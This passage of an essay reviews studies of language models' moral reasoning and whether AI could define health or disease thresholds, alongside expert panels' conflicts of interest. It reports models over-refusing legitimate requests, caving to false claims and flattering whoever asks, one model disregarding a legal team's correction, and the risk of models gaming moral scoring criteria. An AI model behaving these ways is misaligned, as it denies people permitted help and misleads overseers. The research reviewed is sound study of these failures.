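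The differences were modest, although the researchers call this a striking reversal. They gave each system a score, β, relative to a score of zero for the public. The predicted chance that a judge prefers the system's answer to the public's is 1 ÷ (1 + e<sup>−β</sup>). Claude's score for identifying features fell from 0.14 to −0.35, which lowered that chance from about 53% to 41%. The comparison also favoured people, because the researchers used the best of several human answers to each case but only the first answer from each model. The second set of cases was new as well as cluttered. The models may have seen the published cases in training, so part of the drop could have occurred because they could not draw on memory of the new ones.

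Some of the same researchers later ran a much larger test on newer models. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (Kilov, Guyot and colleagues, 2026) used 1,000 cases and eight models: GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.20, GLM 5.1, Qwen 3.6 Plus, Nemotron 3 Super and Gemma 4 31B. Each model listed the morally relevant features of a case, first as written and then with a distraction added, such as an emotional story, pointless details or an unrelated chat. A program then scored how similar the two lists were in meaning, with 1 for a perfect match.

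Lists for unrelated cases scored 0.61 on average. Lists for the same case with and without distractions averaged 0.80 to 0.86, depending on the model. The distractions often changed how many features a model listed but did not seem to change the content much. A far smaller and older model fell to 0.61 or below in several conditions, so the test can detect failure.

A high score is harder to interpret than a low one. The researchers acknowledge that a model would pass if it gave the same generic list every time. The score is also an average over all the features, so it can stay high when a model misses an important one. Suppose a model lists ten features of the leukaemia decision, and a distraction makes it omit insurance. If the other nine features still match at 0.86, and the closest match for insurance scores only 0.60, the average falls from 0.86 to 0.83, which is still in the range the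 tested models achieved. The study is good evidence that newer models can handle distracting details in a written case, but it did not test how they weigh considerations.

### Marking answers against philosophers' criteria

*MoReBench* (2025) examined the reasoning that models write out before they answer. Fifty-three experts in moral philosophy wrote 23,018 criteria for judging answers to 1,000 dilemmas. A criterion might require an answer to consider a particular person's interests, or to avoid recommending something illegal. The experts weighted each criterion by how much it should raise or lower an answer's score, and a second expert reviewed each list of criteria. A language model, GPT-oss-120b, then checked which criteria each answer met.

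The researchers tested fourteen models from the GPT-5, Claude 4, Gemini 2.5, gpt-oss, DeepSeek and Qwen3 families on half of the dilemmas. On average, the models met 81.1% of the criteria for avoiding harmful advice but only 52.7% of those for identifying relevant considerations. They did worst on the criteria closest to weighing, which measured whether their reasoning combined different considerations and made sensible trade-offs. They met an average of 47.9% of these according to the paper's detailed results, but 41.5% according to its discussion.

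Some failures were plain gaps in common sense. Gemini 2.5 Pro did not recognise that students who rely too much on an AI chess tutor might think less for themselves and so play worse in their next tournament. Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 often listed considerations in a detached way and proposed a "nuanced compromise" without concrete steps, which would be little help to a committee that has to choose between 5 billion and 10 billion cells.

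To check their criteria, the researchers asked two groups of experts to write the best reasoning they could, in about 500 words, for thirty of the dilemmas. The groups argued for opposite conclusions and scored an average of 0.53 and 0.55 out of 1. The similarity of the scores suggests that the criteria do not favour one side of a dilemma. The low scores also show that an expert working in 500 words leaves out much of what other experts consider important, so low marks for AI systems do not show that people would do better.

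### Letting the models write the criteria

Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, argue that *MoReBench* underrated the models because it had them write open answers, whereas the experts had written lists of criteria. Zhu and Lazar therefore asked seven models to write their own criteria for 100 of the dilemmas, and used GPT-oss-120b to judge how much of the experts' lists the models' lists covered.

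| Model | Experts' criteria covered by the model's own list (%) | Score of the model's open answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89.0 | 70.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 88.0 | 68.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.6 | 71.9 |
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 86.2 | 53.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 85.7 | 54.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 83.1 | 58.4 |
| LLaMA 3.2 3B | 81.2 | 54.4 |

Zhu and Lazar conclude that models can recognise far more of what matters in these dilemmas than they include in their open answers. That seems right, but the small models' results suggest that writing criteria is also a much easier task. LLaMA 3.2 3B is tiny by current standards, with about 3 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted in training), yet it covered 81.2% of the experts' criteria. LLaMA 3.1 8B covered more than Gemini 2.5 Pro. On average, the three leading models beat the four small ones by less than 3 points at writing criteria, but by about 15 points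 in their open answers.

Almost any language model can apparently list many considerations. Zhu and Lazar accept that writing criteria shows what a model knows, and that organising this knowledge into a reasonable answer is a separate ability. A small model might well list every consideration that matters to the leukaemia threshold and still weigh those considerations badly.

Across eleven models and 100 dilemmas, Zhu and Lazar also counted 5,748 points that the models made and the experts missed, and 2,542 that the experts made and the models missed, a ratio of 2.26 to 1. In one dilemma, a journalist had to decide whether to write about a favourite band after allegations against its singer. GPT-5.4 pointed out that a lifelong fan might be biased, which the experts missed, but it missed their point that the rest of the band might be blameless.

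The ratio could understate the models' advantage, because Zhu and Lazar chose dilemmas in which the experts seemed to have the most to add. But many of the models' extra points were about how to write a good answer, such as linking the reasoning to the conclusion or suggesting practical steps. Without the points labelled in the study as practical wisdom or framing, the ratio falls to about 1.6. On consequences, harms and benefits, the experts made slightly more unique points than the models (917 against 878). Length also affects the ratio. In a sample of 100 dilemmas, GPT-5.4 wrote 3,619 criteria and the experts wrote 2,264, and a longer list is likely to contain more points of every kind, including trivial ones.

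Zhu and Lazar attribute much of the models' low scores on open answers to how the experts worded the scoring criteria. In a dilemma about whether to take medication, one expert required an answer to explain that refusing "leaves your therapist with an unclear path forward", though a good answer could easily make the case another way. GPT-5.4 replaced this with a broader criterion about the practical effects of refusing, including the effects on later treatment. It proposed similar changes throughout, which Gemini 3.1 Pro accepted or replaced. Together they rewrote 44% of the criteria, and the average score of thirteen models rose from 70.9 to 89.3.

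The broader criteria are fairer to answers that take an unexpected approach, but vague answers can also meet them more easily. Suppose a haematologist required an answer to mention that insurers may turn away people with a leukaemia diagnosis. If an editor changed this to "considers the social effects of the diagnosis", an answer that never mentioned insurance could pass. Under the rewritten criteria, the small model Gemma 3 4B scored 89.0 and GPT-5.4 scored 89.9. This kind of moral analysis may be easy enough for both models, or the new criteria may no longer separate careful answers from bland ones.

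Automated judges did nearly all of this scoring. When the *MoReBench* researchers compared GPT-oss-120b's marking with that of human experts, it scored about 76 out of 100 on a standard measure of accuracy. They had tested it on marking answers, but Zhu and Lazar also used it to decide whether two lists made the same moral points. GPT-5.4, which helped to decide which points were unique to one side, also had the highest ratio of any model, 4.44 to 1. Lazar also co-wrote the 1,000-case study of distractions, in which Kilov and colleagues compare using models to judge one another's moral sensitivity to "having the students mark each other's homework".

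### When people disagree

Defining a contested concept requires recognising that competent people disagree about it, and why. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) compared models' responses to real dilemmas with people's. The models' responses matched people's when people largely agreed with one another, but failed to capture the range of opinion when people were divided, and relied on a narrower set of values.

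This is a serious weakness in anything that defines health. A model with this weakness, if asked about the precancerous change that divided Consorti and colleagues' respondents, might give the more popular answer and the most popular reason for it. A committee reading that answer might not realise that there was anything to discuss.

The gap shrank substantially when the researchers prompted the models to consider a wider range of values. This fits Zhu and Lazar's view that models can recognise more considerations than they mention. It also means that whoever writes the prompt has considerable influence over which values a model takes into account.

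*MoReBench* also tested models on reasoning according to a particular moral theory. They scored 65.9% on average with Kant's ethics of duty and 64.8% with utilitarianism, which aims at the greatest total welfare. They scored 58.0% with Aristotle's virtue ethics, which asks what a person of good character would do. The lowest score, 56.7%, was for David Gauthier's contractarianism, which bases morality on terms that self-interested people would agree to. So models can reason from several standpoints, as Haas and colleagues expected, but not equally well. A hospital that asked one model to argue for several definitions of health might get a better case for some than for others, for reasons unrelated to their merits.

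### Advising people and deciding for them

Some philosophers have proposed artificial moral assistants, which would help people make moral decisions. Galatolo, Rappuoli and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Ethical Alignment*, distinguish an assistant that decides what is right from one that supports a person's own deliberation. They reject the first kind, partly because people disagree about which moral theory it should use, and partly because people who stop making moral decisions may lose the ability to make them. But an assistant that simply applied each user's principles could never challenge a bad principle.

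Galatolo and colleagues want an assistant to set out its reasoning in steps. It should identify the possible actions and their likely consequences, work out what abstract values such as honesty require in the situation, and then compare the consequences with those requirements. In the leukaemia case, honesty might require a doctor to tell a man that his blood count is abnormal, but it would not settle whether to call his condition leukaemia.

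One study tested popular open models, which anyone can download. The results varied greatly. The models had particular trouble with abductive reasoning, which means finding the most plausible interpretation rather than deducing what must follow. Working out what fairness requires of an insurer seems to require this kind of reasoning, because very little follows from the word "fairness" alone. Because the study left out closed models, it doesn't show whether the leading ones have the same trouble.

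A good assistant also has to recognise when a rule does not deserve to be followed. Lazar's *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* describes a study he did with Cameron Pattison and Lorenzo Manuali, in which users asked models for help getting around unjust, illegitimate or absurd rules. For comparison, the study also included requests that a model ought to refuse. OpenAI's GPT models refused at nearly the same high rate in every condition. xAI's Grok made the opposite mistake, helping with many of the harmful requests too. Claude and Gemini were better, though not perfect, at telling the two kinds of request apart.

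Lazar thinks this failure comes from how companies train their models, not from a lack of ability. Either way, it matters for medicine, where the kidney equation with the race term was standard for years. A system that assumes every official rule deserves compliance would be a poor choice for deciding when to replace one.

Lazar distinguishes analytical competence, the ability to recognise and understand reasons, from practical competence, the disposition to act on them. Nearly all these studies measure analytical competence in short written cases. He points out that the writer of even a five-hundred-word summary has already picked out most of what matters. His group has also started testing models on video and has labelled 190 clips, but it has no human results for comparison.

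Lazar considers moral competence "either solved or solvable" for reasoning about single written cases. He co-wrote several of the studies behind this claim, which is more convincing for some abilities than for others. Newer models seem to identify the relevant considerations in a written case about as well as people do. The evidence on how well they weigh those considerations is much more limited. It consists mainly of the public's preferences among answers to 24 cases, using models from 2025 or earlier, and of automated scores for how well models combined considerations. Companies have since released stronger models, so the failures found in these tests may be out of date, but no comparable test shows that they are. Lazar thinks the harder problem is whether a model's judgements fit together across many cases.

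### Questions with no checkable answer

AI systems have become extremely good at mathematics, but they may not reason as well about ethics. Developers can give a model millions of mathematical problems, check the answers automatically and reward the correct ones. They cannot check a moral trade-off in the same way.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with verifiable answers and on open-ended ones. They still expect AI to keep improving quickly. If they are right about the gap, excellent results in mathematics are weak evidence that a system should define health.

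*MoReBench* found only weak correlations between models' scores for moral reasoning and either their scores on tests of mathematics, programming and general knowledge or users' preferences. The correlations ranged from −0.245 to 0.216, where 1 would mean that the scores rose together perfectly and 0 that they were unrelated. Gemini 2.5 Pro, known for its results in mathematics and programming competitions, did badly on moral trade-offs.

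With only about fourteen models, however, a correlation of 0.2 is compatible with anything from a moderate negative relationship to a strong positive one. The measure may also have hidden a connection, because the researchers scored the models' written thinking. Smaller models often did better than larger ones, possibly because they wrote out steps that larger models did not need to. For some closed models, the researchers could see only a summary of the thinking. In Zhu and Lazar's data, which cover final answers, the three leading models clearly beat the four small, older ones. But a newer small model, Qwen 3.5 9B, scored about as well as Claude Opus 4.6. This suggests that something in the newer models' training, and not just their size, helps with moral questions.

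Developers could try to close the gap by making moral questions checkable. If they can score answers against criteria written by philosophers or by a model, they can also use those scores as a reward in training. Lazar thinks it would be "trivial" to improve models' answers this way. The improvement might be real, as when medical students learn from marked essays. But a model trained to satisfy the criteria could also get better at imitating good reasoning. That would make the facsimile problem worse, because the model's scores could no longer show whether its reasoning or its imitation had improved. Developers would also have to choose whose criteria to use, and people who disagree about what health is would choose different ones.

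Defining a disease involves both predictions and judgements about trade-offs. Researchers can test a model's fracture forecasts by following patients for ten years, but this does not test its choice of threshold for diagnosing osteoporosis. Accurate forecasts are weak evidence of good judgement about trade-offs, but a committee that has found the forecasts reliable may be tempted to trust the choice of threshold too.

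## Whether AI judgements are steady and change for good reasons

A model could sensibly weigh early warning against distress and recommend a leukaemia threshold of 10 billion cells, then recommend 5 billion the next day because someone worded the question differently. That person would have unknowingly chosen the definition. Ethical commitment requires a model to be steady enough to avoid this, though the model can still change its verdict when a relevant fact changes.

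Steady and stubborn committees both keep their answer when a question is reworded, so rewording alone cannot distinguish them. A committee that yields to pressure may seem open-minded because it changes its view after a discussion, even if nobody has given it a new reason. A committee that is neither stubborn nor easily pressured can still be wrong, for example if it always gives too much weight to cost.

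### Four conditions for a coherent verdict

In *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (September 2026), Arno Libert, Derck Prinzhorn and Daan Henselmans tried to measure steadiness without deciding which verdicts are right. They proposed four conditions:

- Stability: the verdict does not depend on wording, punctuation or other details that make no moral difference.
- Monotonicity: as one relevant quantity rises, such as the amount of harm, the verdict may stay the same or move in one direction, but it may not go back and forth.
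- Decisiveness: a model that faces the same case many times nearly always gives the same answer. Always waiting for a human counts as decisive.
- Pareto viability: the model does not choose an option when everyone involved prefers another one and everyone in authority permits it.

They tested nine models in three scenarios. In each, the model played an agent that had to decide whether to take a particular action. One agent finds a leak at an industrial plant. An engineer asks it to enter a code that would stop the leak, but its instructions forbid this without a manager's approval. Another has to decide whether to recommend a more expensive plan to a confused elderly customer who has already declined one. The third works for a financial company and can either answer a customer's question about what the company does with personal data or just send a link to the privacy policy.

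The researchers wrote each scenario in five wordings and at five levels of escalation, such as a leak that stays contained or one that poisons a nature reserve and a school. They ran each of these 25 versions 100 times. They then made 50 more versions by adding information that settled the dilemma, 25 in favour of the action and 25 against it, and ran each of those 20 times. This gave 3,500 trials per scenario and 10,500 per model.

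### Calculating stability

The stability score compares how much a model's answers vary between wordings with the most they could vary. For example, a researcher might ask a model whether a certain blood count is leukaemia, using three wordings 100 times each. If the answer is yes 20 times for the first wording, 50 times for the second and 80 times for the third, the rates of yes answers are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, and their average is 0.5.

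1. Square each rate's distance from the average, add the squares and divide by one less than the number of wordings: (0.09 + 0 + 0.09) ÷ 2 = 0.09.
2. Subtract the variation that chance alone would produce in 100 runs, which is 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 100 = 0.0025. This leaves 0.0875.
3. Divide by the largest possible variation. With three wordings this is one third, which occurs when one wording always gets a yes and the other two never do. The result is 0.2625.
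4. Take the square root, about 0.51, and subtract it from 1. The stability score is 0.49, where 1 would mean that wording made no difference.

If we add a much higher blood count, and the model answers yes 90 times in every wording, the variation for that count is zero. The average over both counts is then 0.04375, and the score rises to 0.64. A respectable score can therefore hide serious instability in the borderline cases, where a committee most needs help.

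A model that takes the action half the time at every level scores 0 for decisiveness, and one that guesses in the settled cases scores 0 for Pareto viability. The overall score is the geometric mean of the four scores, so a zero on any condition makes the overall score zero.

### What the nine models did

| Model | Chemical leak | Data policy | Expensive plan | Average | Largest shift from rewording (percentage points) |
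|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.75 | 88 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 0.98 | 0.35 | 0.87 | 0.73 | 55 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.60 | 0.81 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 99 |
| Llama 3.3 | 1.00 | 0.36 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 73 |
| Mistral Large 2512 | 0.99 | 0.23 | 0.77 | 0.67 | 46 |
| GLM 5.1 | 0.76 | 0.45 | 0.76 | 0.66 | 86 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.99 | 0.21 | 0.64 | 0.61 | 77 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.89 | 0.19 | 0.75 | 0.61 | 75 |
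| GPT-5.4 | 0.54 | 0.41 | 0.64 | 0.53 | 97 |

No model met all four conditions in all three scenarios. At one level of escalation, Claude Sonnet 4.6 almost always took the action under one wording and almost never under another, a shift of 99 percentage points. This was the largest shift in fifteen comparisons for that model, and its typical shift was smaller. But eight of the nine models shifted by more than 50 points in at least one comparison.

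Steadiness in one scenario did not predict steadiness in another. Claude answered the customer's question about personal data nearly every time, at every level. Kimi K2.6 usually sent the link instead. Both scored about 0.8, because the scoring favours neither policy. Six of the other models chose almost at random in that scenario.

The models did better as the stakes rose. Only five of the 27 combinations of model and scenario scored below 0.9 for monotonicity, so the models usually either held their position or moved in one direction.

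Claude's firmness about disclosure also made it stubborn. It insisted on giving the customer details even after the legal team had said the internal documents contained errors and the customer had asked to read the policy online instead. In the same scenario, GPT-5.4 was unsteady while the dilemma was open, but it always did the right thing once new information had settled the matter. A health committee might prefer GPT-5.4's fault, since the committee could at least correct the model.

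Libert and colleagues warn that a model can raise three of its four scores by holding a firm preference, so training models to score well might make them rigid. They also leave open why rewording has such large effects. The wording may partly obscure a model's settled view, in which case a committee could ask the question in fifty ways and take the most common answer. But the model may have no settled view, and then the most common answer would depend on which fifty wordings the committee chose.

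### How often wording changes a verdict

*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) gives more typical figures. Four models judged 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly, each in its original form and in eleven altered versions. Small edits, such as different weather, changed 7.5% of verdicts, about as many as changed when the models judged the same post again. Retelling the story from a different point of view changed 24.3%. In a smaller sample of original posts, 22.8% of verdicts changed when the models were asked to explain before giving a verdict.

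In one post, a man had tried to talk his girlfriend out of drinking caffeinated tea because caffeine made her anxious. Three of the four models blamed nobody. When the researchers replaced his closing question about whether he was in the wrong with "I don't think I did anything wrong here", three models blamed him. His actions were the same, although a reader might take his lack of doubt as evidence about his character. Additions of this kind may be relevant, but they changed 10.8% of verdicts overall, fewer than changing the point of view did.

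Verdicts that blamed both people or neither changed 2.7 times as often as verdicts that blamed one. Models seem to be least steady in ambiguous cases, which suggests they may also be unsteady on contested concepts. Wording may hardly matter when the answer is clearer. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) gave four models choices such as whether to shelter a dog or a watercolour from the rain first, and rewording 262 of the questions had no reliable effect.

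Models respond to facts that plausibly matter. In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026), extra details about consequences, emotions or relationships made most models 5 to 15 points more likely to break a moral rule, and details about consequences had the largest effect. Models should respond to such details, but no one has established how much.

### Bad smells and the answer "no"

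*Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (Shaw, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) tested models on moral questions preceded by short passages or pictures. The 60 distractors included a pleasant picnic, a foul smell and a blank wall. In difficult dilemmas, the passages changed the probability of a model's choice by 10 to 21 percentage points on average. In easy ones, unpleasant passages made Llama 3.2 3B about 30 percentage points less likely to choose the moral option. Telling models to ignore irrelevant context did not reliably help.

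Most of that 30-point fall came from adding any passage at all, since unpleasant passages lowered the probability by at most 9 points more than neutral ones in any model. Three of the four models that read the passages were also very small, and the effects on the fourth, GPT-4.1, were weaker. *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?* (2026) found that emotional wording reversed up to 20% of verdicts and likewise had less effect on more capable models.

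Other biases come from the form of the question. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, compared models with people on realistic dilemmas. Their 2024 draft, *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making*, reports that the models favoured inaction more strongly than people did. Most also leaned towards answering "no", so asking the opposite question could reverse their advice. According to 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*, this lean ranged from 9.8 to 33.7 points in the four models, compared with 4.6 points in people.

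A model with this bias might deny that a man with a slightly raised blood count has a disease, and then deny that he is healthy. A bias towards inaction would also favour the definition doctors already use, and might have helped to keep the race term in the kidney equation. Cheung and colleagues traced both biases to the training that turns a language model into a chatbot, which suggests that developers could reduce them. The four models they tested, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, are now old.

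### Yielding to the wrong things

Wang and Koch (2026), in *Beyond Sycophancy*, studied what makes models change their answers. They recorded eight models' answers to 78 moral dilemmas on a seven-point scale, then told each model that it had previously given a different answer. GPT-4o came to favour the falsely attributed answer in 91% of trials, compared with 44% when the researchers attributed it to the user and 17% when they attributed it to another AI. The five newer models came to favour the answer falsely attributed to them less often, in 12% to 42% of trials.

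In another experiment, each model discussed its answer with three copies of itself, some or all of which disagreed. The two less capable models lost confidence with each additional copy that disagreed. The more capable ones held firm when two copies disagreed and one agreed. When all three disagreed, the more capable models gave up their first answer in 41.5% of trials, and the less capable ones in 91.5%.

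A model's earlier answer is not evidence about a dilemma, and neither is the number of copies that disagree with it. Wang and Koch also found that models gave less weight to positions far from their own, even when the arguments were equally persuasive. A model that favoured 5 billion cells might therefore accept a weak argument for 6 billion and resist a strong one for 20 billion, so it would change its answer too easily in the first case and not easily enough in the second.

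A model can also side with whoever is asking, even when both parties to the same conflict ask. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) describes this as moral sycophancy. Such a model could agree with a patient who thinks his condition is a disease and with an insurer who thinks it is not. Training that makes verdicts firmer may not fix this. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) reports that training models to reward their own moral arguments made them decisive but easily swayed.

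### Reasons that do not match choices

A committee can argue with a model only if the model's stated reasons affect its choices. Suppose a model recommends a higher threshold, and its stated reason is that the lower one causes distress. If distress had no influence on the recommendation, a study showing that patients are not distressed would not change it.

In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026) looked for mismatches in more than 600 answers that 13 models gave to six moral dilemmas. One was the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's story of Heinz, who must decide whether to steal a drug for his dying wife. Kohlberg sorted moral reasoning into six stages, from avoiding punishment to acting on universal principles. A language model assigned 86% of the answers to the top two stages, which account for about 20% of human reasoning.

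The models' reasons generally matched their choices, with an association of 0.61 on a scale from 0 to 1. But some models gave reasons from the top two stages and chose actions that the researchers associated with stages 3 and 4. GPT-OSS-120B, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-80B had the largest gaps between reasons and choices, and large models trained for reasoning had the smallest.

But Kohlberg's stages classify reasons, and people at any stage might steal the drug or refuse to, so the gaps depend partly on how the researchers matched actions to stages. Kasat and colleagues also found that each model reasoned at almost the same stage in every dilemma, and concluded that the models were not responding to the problems. That conclusion is too strong, because a judge who appeals to people's rights in every case may still look closely at how the cases differ. A better test would remove whichever fact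 a model cites as decisive from the dilemma and see whether the model's choice changes.

*Normative Conflicts and Shallow AI Alignment* (Millière, 2025) gives a more general reason for doubt. Developers train models to be helpful, honest and harmless, and these norms can conflict. Millière argues that people can often resist manipulation by stopping to consider which norm matters more in the situation. He thinks models have only learned habits of response, so someone can get them to break one norm by appealing to another. He held that models trained to reason had not overcome this weakness.

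Definitions of disease involve similar conflicts, such as between telling a man plainly about a risk and sparing him a frightening label. But a successful manipulation does not show that a model never deliberates, since con artists also fool people who deliberate. Millière's argument is stronger as a warning about drug companies and insurers, who would have much to gain from finding the arguments that shift a model's threshold for disease.

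### How people compare

None of these studies asked a model to define health. Libert and colleagues forced agents to choose between two actions under time pressure, whereas a committee can ask for more evidence, take months or recommend a range. They also did not test people, so the 99-point shift does not show that people would do better.

Framing sways people too. Shaw and colleagues cite experiments in which the smell of cinnamon rolls made shoppers more helpful and the noise of a lawnmower made passers-by less helpful, though critics dispute some of this research. Doctors also have biases, but *Artificial intelligence exhibits human-like cognitive errors in medical reasoning* (Petrova, 2025) describes a study in which AI models often had larger ones.

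The conference that set the threshold for osteoporosis met in 1992, and it might have chosen a different number if its agenda had been worded differently. Nobody can rerun the conference 100 times to check. But once the number was published, every doctor could use the same one. A model's definition would be just as steady after publication, even if the model might have written a different one if asked again. That instability would make the original choice arbitrary, but it would do more harm if hospitals asked the model about each patient, because two people with identical blood test results could then receive different diagnoses.

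### A test for defining a disease

A direct test could use an invented condition, such as a protein in the blood that sometimes leads to kidney failure, so that models could not repeat a published answer. Libert and colleagues had reason to worry about this, since three models never broke the law in 27,000 trials of an older, published scenario about insider trading, perhaps because they recognised the story. Testers would present the same facts in a guideline committee's memo, a patient's letter and an insurer's query, and ask each time whether a person with a given level of the protein has a disease. They would also ask whether the person is healthy, to detect models that answer no to every question.

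Testers could then raise the share of people who become ill within ten years from 1% to 80%. A model that follows Boorse might not change its verdict, because for him disease depends on whether the body is malfunctioning now. Another might start calling the condition a disease at 30%. Either would be acceptable, but a model that switched at 30% and switched back at 50% would fail. For a settled case, testers could offer two diagnostic thresholds that both catch everyone who needs treatment. One would diagnose a thousand fewer people who don't need treatment, and would have the support of patients, doctors and insurers.

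To test for both stubbornness and yielding too easily, a doctor would first repeat an objection several times without adding anything, and later present a trial showing that early treatment works. The model should keep its judgement after the repetition and reconsider it after the trial. Separate panels of doctors and patients should judge the same versions, and each panel should see only one wording so that nobody is influenced by an earlier answer.

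The hardest part would be deciding what counts as mere rewording. *Artificial Intolerance* (2026) offers a partial guide. Clinical experts wrote neutral and stigmatising versions of patients' notes with identical vital signs and laboratory results, and the stigmatising language skewed AI models' decisions. A patient's need for painkillers does not depend on whether a doctor described him rudely. But when the question is what to call a condition, the effect of a word can be a relevant fact. Peter Allen lost his chance of ordinary life insurance because his condition was called "leukaemia" rather than "a raised B-cell count", though his blood would have been the same under either name.

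Age raises the same problem. A tester who expects a model to give the same verdict on the bones of a 30-year-old woman and an 80-year-old woman has already decided that the two belong in one reference class. The test can be neutral only when all sides agree on whether a change is relevant, and people who disagree about health also disagree about whether some changes are relevant.

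## The case for delegating definitions to automated systems

A model that passed a test for defining diseases would still have to compete with the people who define them now. The best argument for delegation starts from those people's mistakes:

1. Somebody has to fix working definitions.
2. The people who fix them are fallible and inconsistent, and some have conflicts of interest.
3. An automated system could do the job at least as well.
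4. If people can see the system's reasons and change its results, they can find and undo its errors.
5. So people may delegate the job to it.

The first premise is hard to deny, because a laboratory has to print something on a patient's report. The second and third depend on how well people and machines define diseases, and the fourth assumes that openness and reversal protect patients. The argument is comparative, so the system only has to be no worse at defining diseases than the people it replaces. The conclusion is also modest. Delegating a decision means keeping the right to take it back, so someone could accept this argument and still think that no AI system should have the final say.

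### The record of expert panels

Moynihan, Cooke and colleagues (2013), in *Expanding Disease Definitions in Guidelines and Expert Panel Ties to Industry*, examined how American panels had changed the definitions of common conditions. They chose conditions that were expensive to treat or accounted for a lot of drug spending, and looked for the latest panel decision on each since 2000. They found 16 publications on 14 conditions, including high blood pressure, depression and Alzheimer's disease. Ten proposed changes that would widen the definition, one proposed narrowing it, and the effect of the other five was unclear.

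Some panels lowered a threshold, some adopted a test that detects the disease earlier, and some created a new category for people who are not yet ill, as a 2003 panel did with "pre-hypertension". Bristol-Myers Squibb, Merck and Novartis all sold drugs for high blood pressure, and each had financial ties to eight of that panel's eleven members. Across the 14 panels that published disclosures, an average of 75% of members had ties to drug or device companies, and people with such ties chaired 12 of the panels.

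These figures do not show that money changed the definitions. The only panel that narrowed one, for anaemia in kidney disease, had ties among 88% of its members, while the rheumatoid arthritis panel widened its definition with ties among 49%. Almost every panel had some members with ties, so there were few panels without ties for comparison. Widening a definition is also not always a mistake. *Using Evidence to Combat Overdiagnosis and Overtreatment* points out that an early diagnosis of high blood pressure can lead people to change their habits or start treatment in time.

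No panel rigorously assessed the harm its changes might do, though six briefly mentioned possible harms. The panel on heart attacks noted that its new definition might affect patients' life insurance and careers, the same kind of harm that Peter Allen suffered from the word "leukaemia". A panel that has not estimated such harms cannot weigh them properly, however honest its members are.

Other studies suggest that conflicts of interest are common. The American Psychiatric Association introduced a disclosure policy for the fifth edition of the DSM, but *A Comparison of DSM-IV and DSM-5 Panel Members' Financial Associations with Industry* (Cosgrove and Krimsky, 2012) found that conflicts did not decline. Nearly 70% of the task force had ties to drug companies, up from 57% for the previous edition, according to the editorial *Does Conflict of Interest Disclosure Worsen Bias?* (2012). *Doctors'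 Conflict-of-Interest; What it Looks Like and What to do About it* reports that 55 of the 92 American physicians who worked on the DSM's 2022 revision had received payments from industry. It also cites a review of 37 studies in which 45% of 14,764 guideline authors had at least one conflict.

In that review the share of authors with conflicts ranged from 6% to 100%, so some groups can evidently work with few conflicted members. The second premise therefore supports reforming panels as much as replacing them. In 2011 the Institute of Medicine, an American advisory body, recommended that the chairs of guideline panels have no conflicts and that only a minority of members have any.

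Even doctors with nothing to gain disagree. In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026), Chandak, Alkin and colleagues gave 25 American doctors 50 clinical dilemmas, each with two medically reasonable options. In 24 of the dilemmas, neither option got more than 70% of the votes. A person's own answers can also change. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024) describes a study in which people chose between kidney patients, and their answers were often unstable when they later saw some of the same pairs again. A panel hides this variation by publishing a single number, but different members, or the same members on another day, might have published a different one.

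### An algorithm trained on ethics cases

Meier and colleagues built METHAD, a clinical ethics algorithm, to advise whether a treatment should go ahead. A doctor, ideally with the patient, answers about twenty questions, such as how much the treatment might lengthen the patient's life and how able she is to decide for herself. The answers go into a network of 21 points joined by 54 connections. Some points represent facts about the patient, others represent principles such as autonomy, and one represents the recommendation.

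Each connection has a weight, which may be negative. Suppose, with invented weights, that autonomy depends on the patient's capacity to decide (weight 0.9) and on being an adult (weight 0.6). For a fully capable adult, the total is 0.9 + 0.6 = 1.5. An S-shaped curve converts this to a number between 0 and 1, for example 1 ÷ (1 + e<sup>−1.5</sup>), or about 0.82. If the patient is a third as capable, the total is 0.3 + 0.6 = 0.9 and autonomy drops to about 0.71. The program passes these numbers along the other connections and repeats the calculation until they settle. A final value near 0 is strong advice against the treatment, and one near 1 is strong advice in favour.

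The researchers drew the network by hand but let the program learn the weights. It started with random sets of weights, kept those that produced answers closest to the right ones, combined them and added occasional random changes. The right answers came from 69 cases, mostly in textbooks and casebooks. Where a book gave no answer, the team's own ethicists decided what a hospital ethics committee would probably recommend. Meier and colleagues rejected court rulings as a source because what is legal is not always ethical, and public surveys because a survey could not include enough detail about each patient.

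METHAD's output matched these answers in 92% of the cases used to train it and 75% of new cases. Among the new cases, agreement was highest when patients refused treatment (92%) and lower when patients or families wanted treatment that was unlikely to work (60%). Agreement was only 27% in mental health, but there were just three such cases.

An early version of METHAD gave too much support to treating competent patients against their will, such as Jehovah's Witnesses who refuse blood transfusions, because it had learned from many of its training cases that a large benefit at low risk justifies treatment. The researchers added examples in which the patient's refusal was decisive, and the results improved. The fourth premise describes this kind of correction, but the researchers could find the error because nearly all ethicists agree about such patients. If METHAD had recommended a leukaemia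 threshold of 5 billion cells, they would have had no agreed answer to check it against.

METHAD also left out justice, the fourth of Beauchamp and Childress's principles, because people disagree about how to distribute health care fairly. A hospital can often advise a single patient without settling that question, but a panel that defines a disease cannot easily avoid it, because the definition affects who gets insurance, treatment and time off work.

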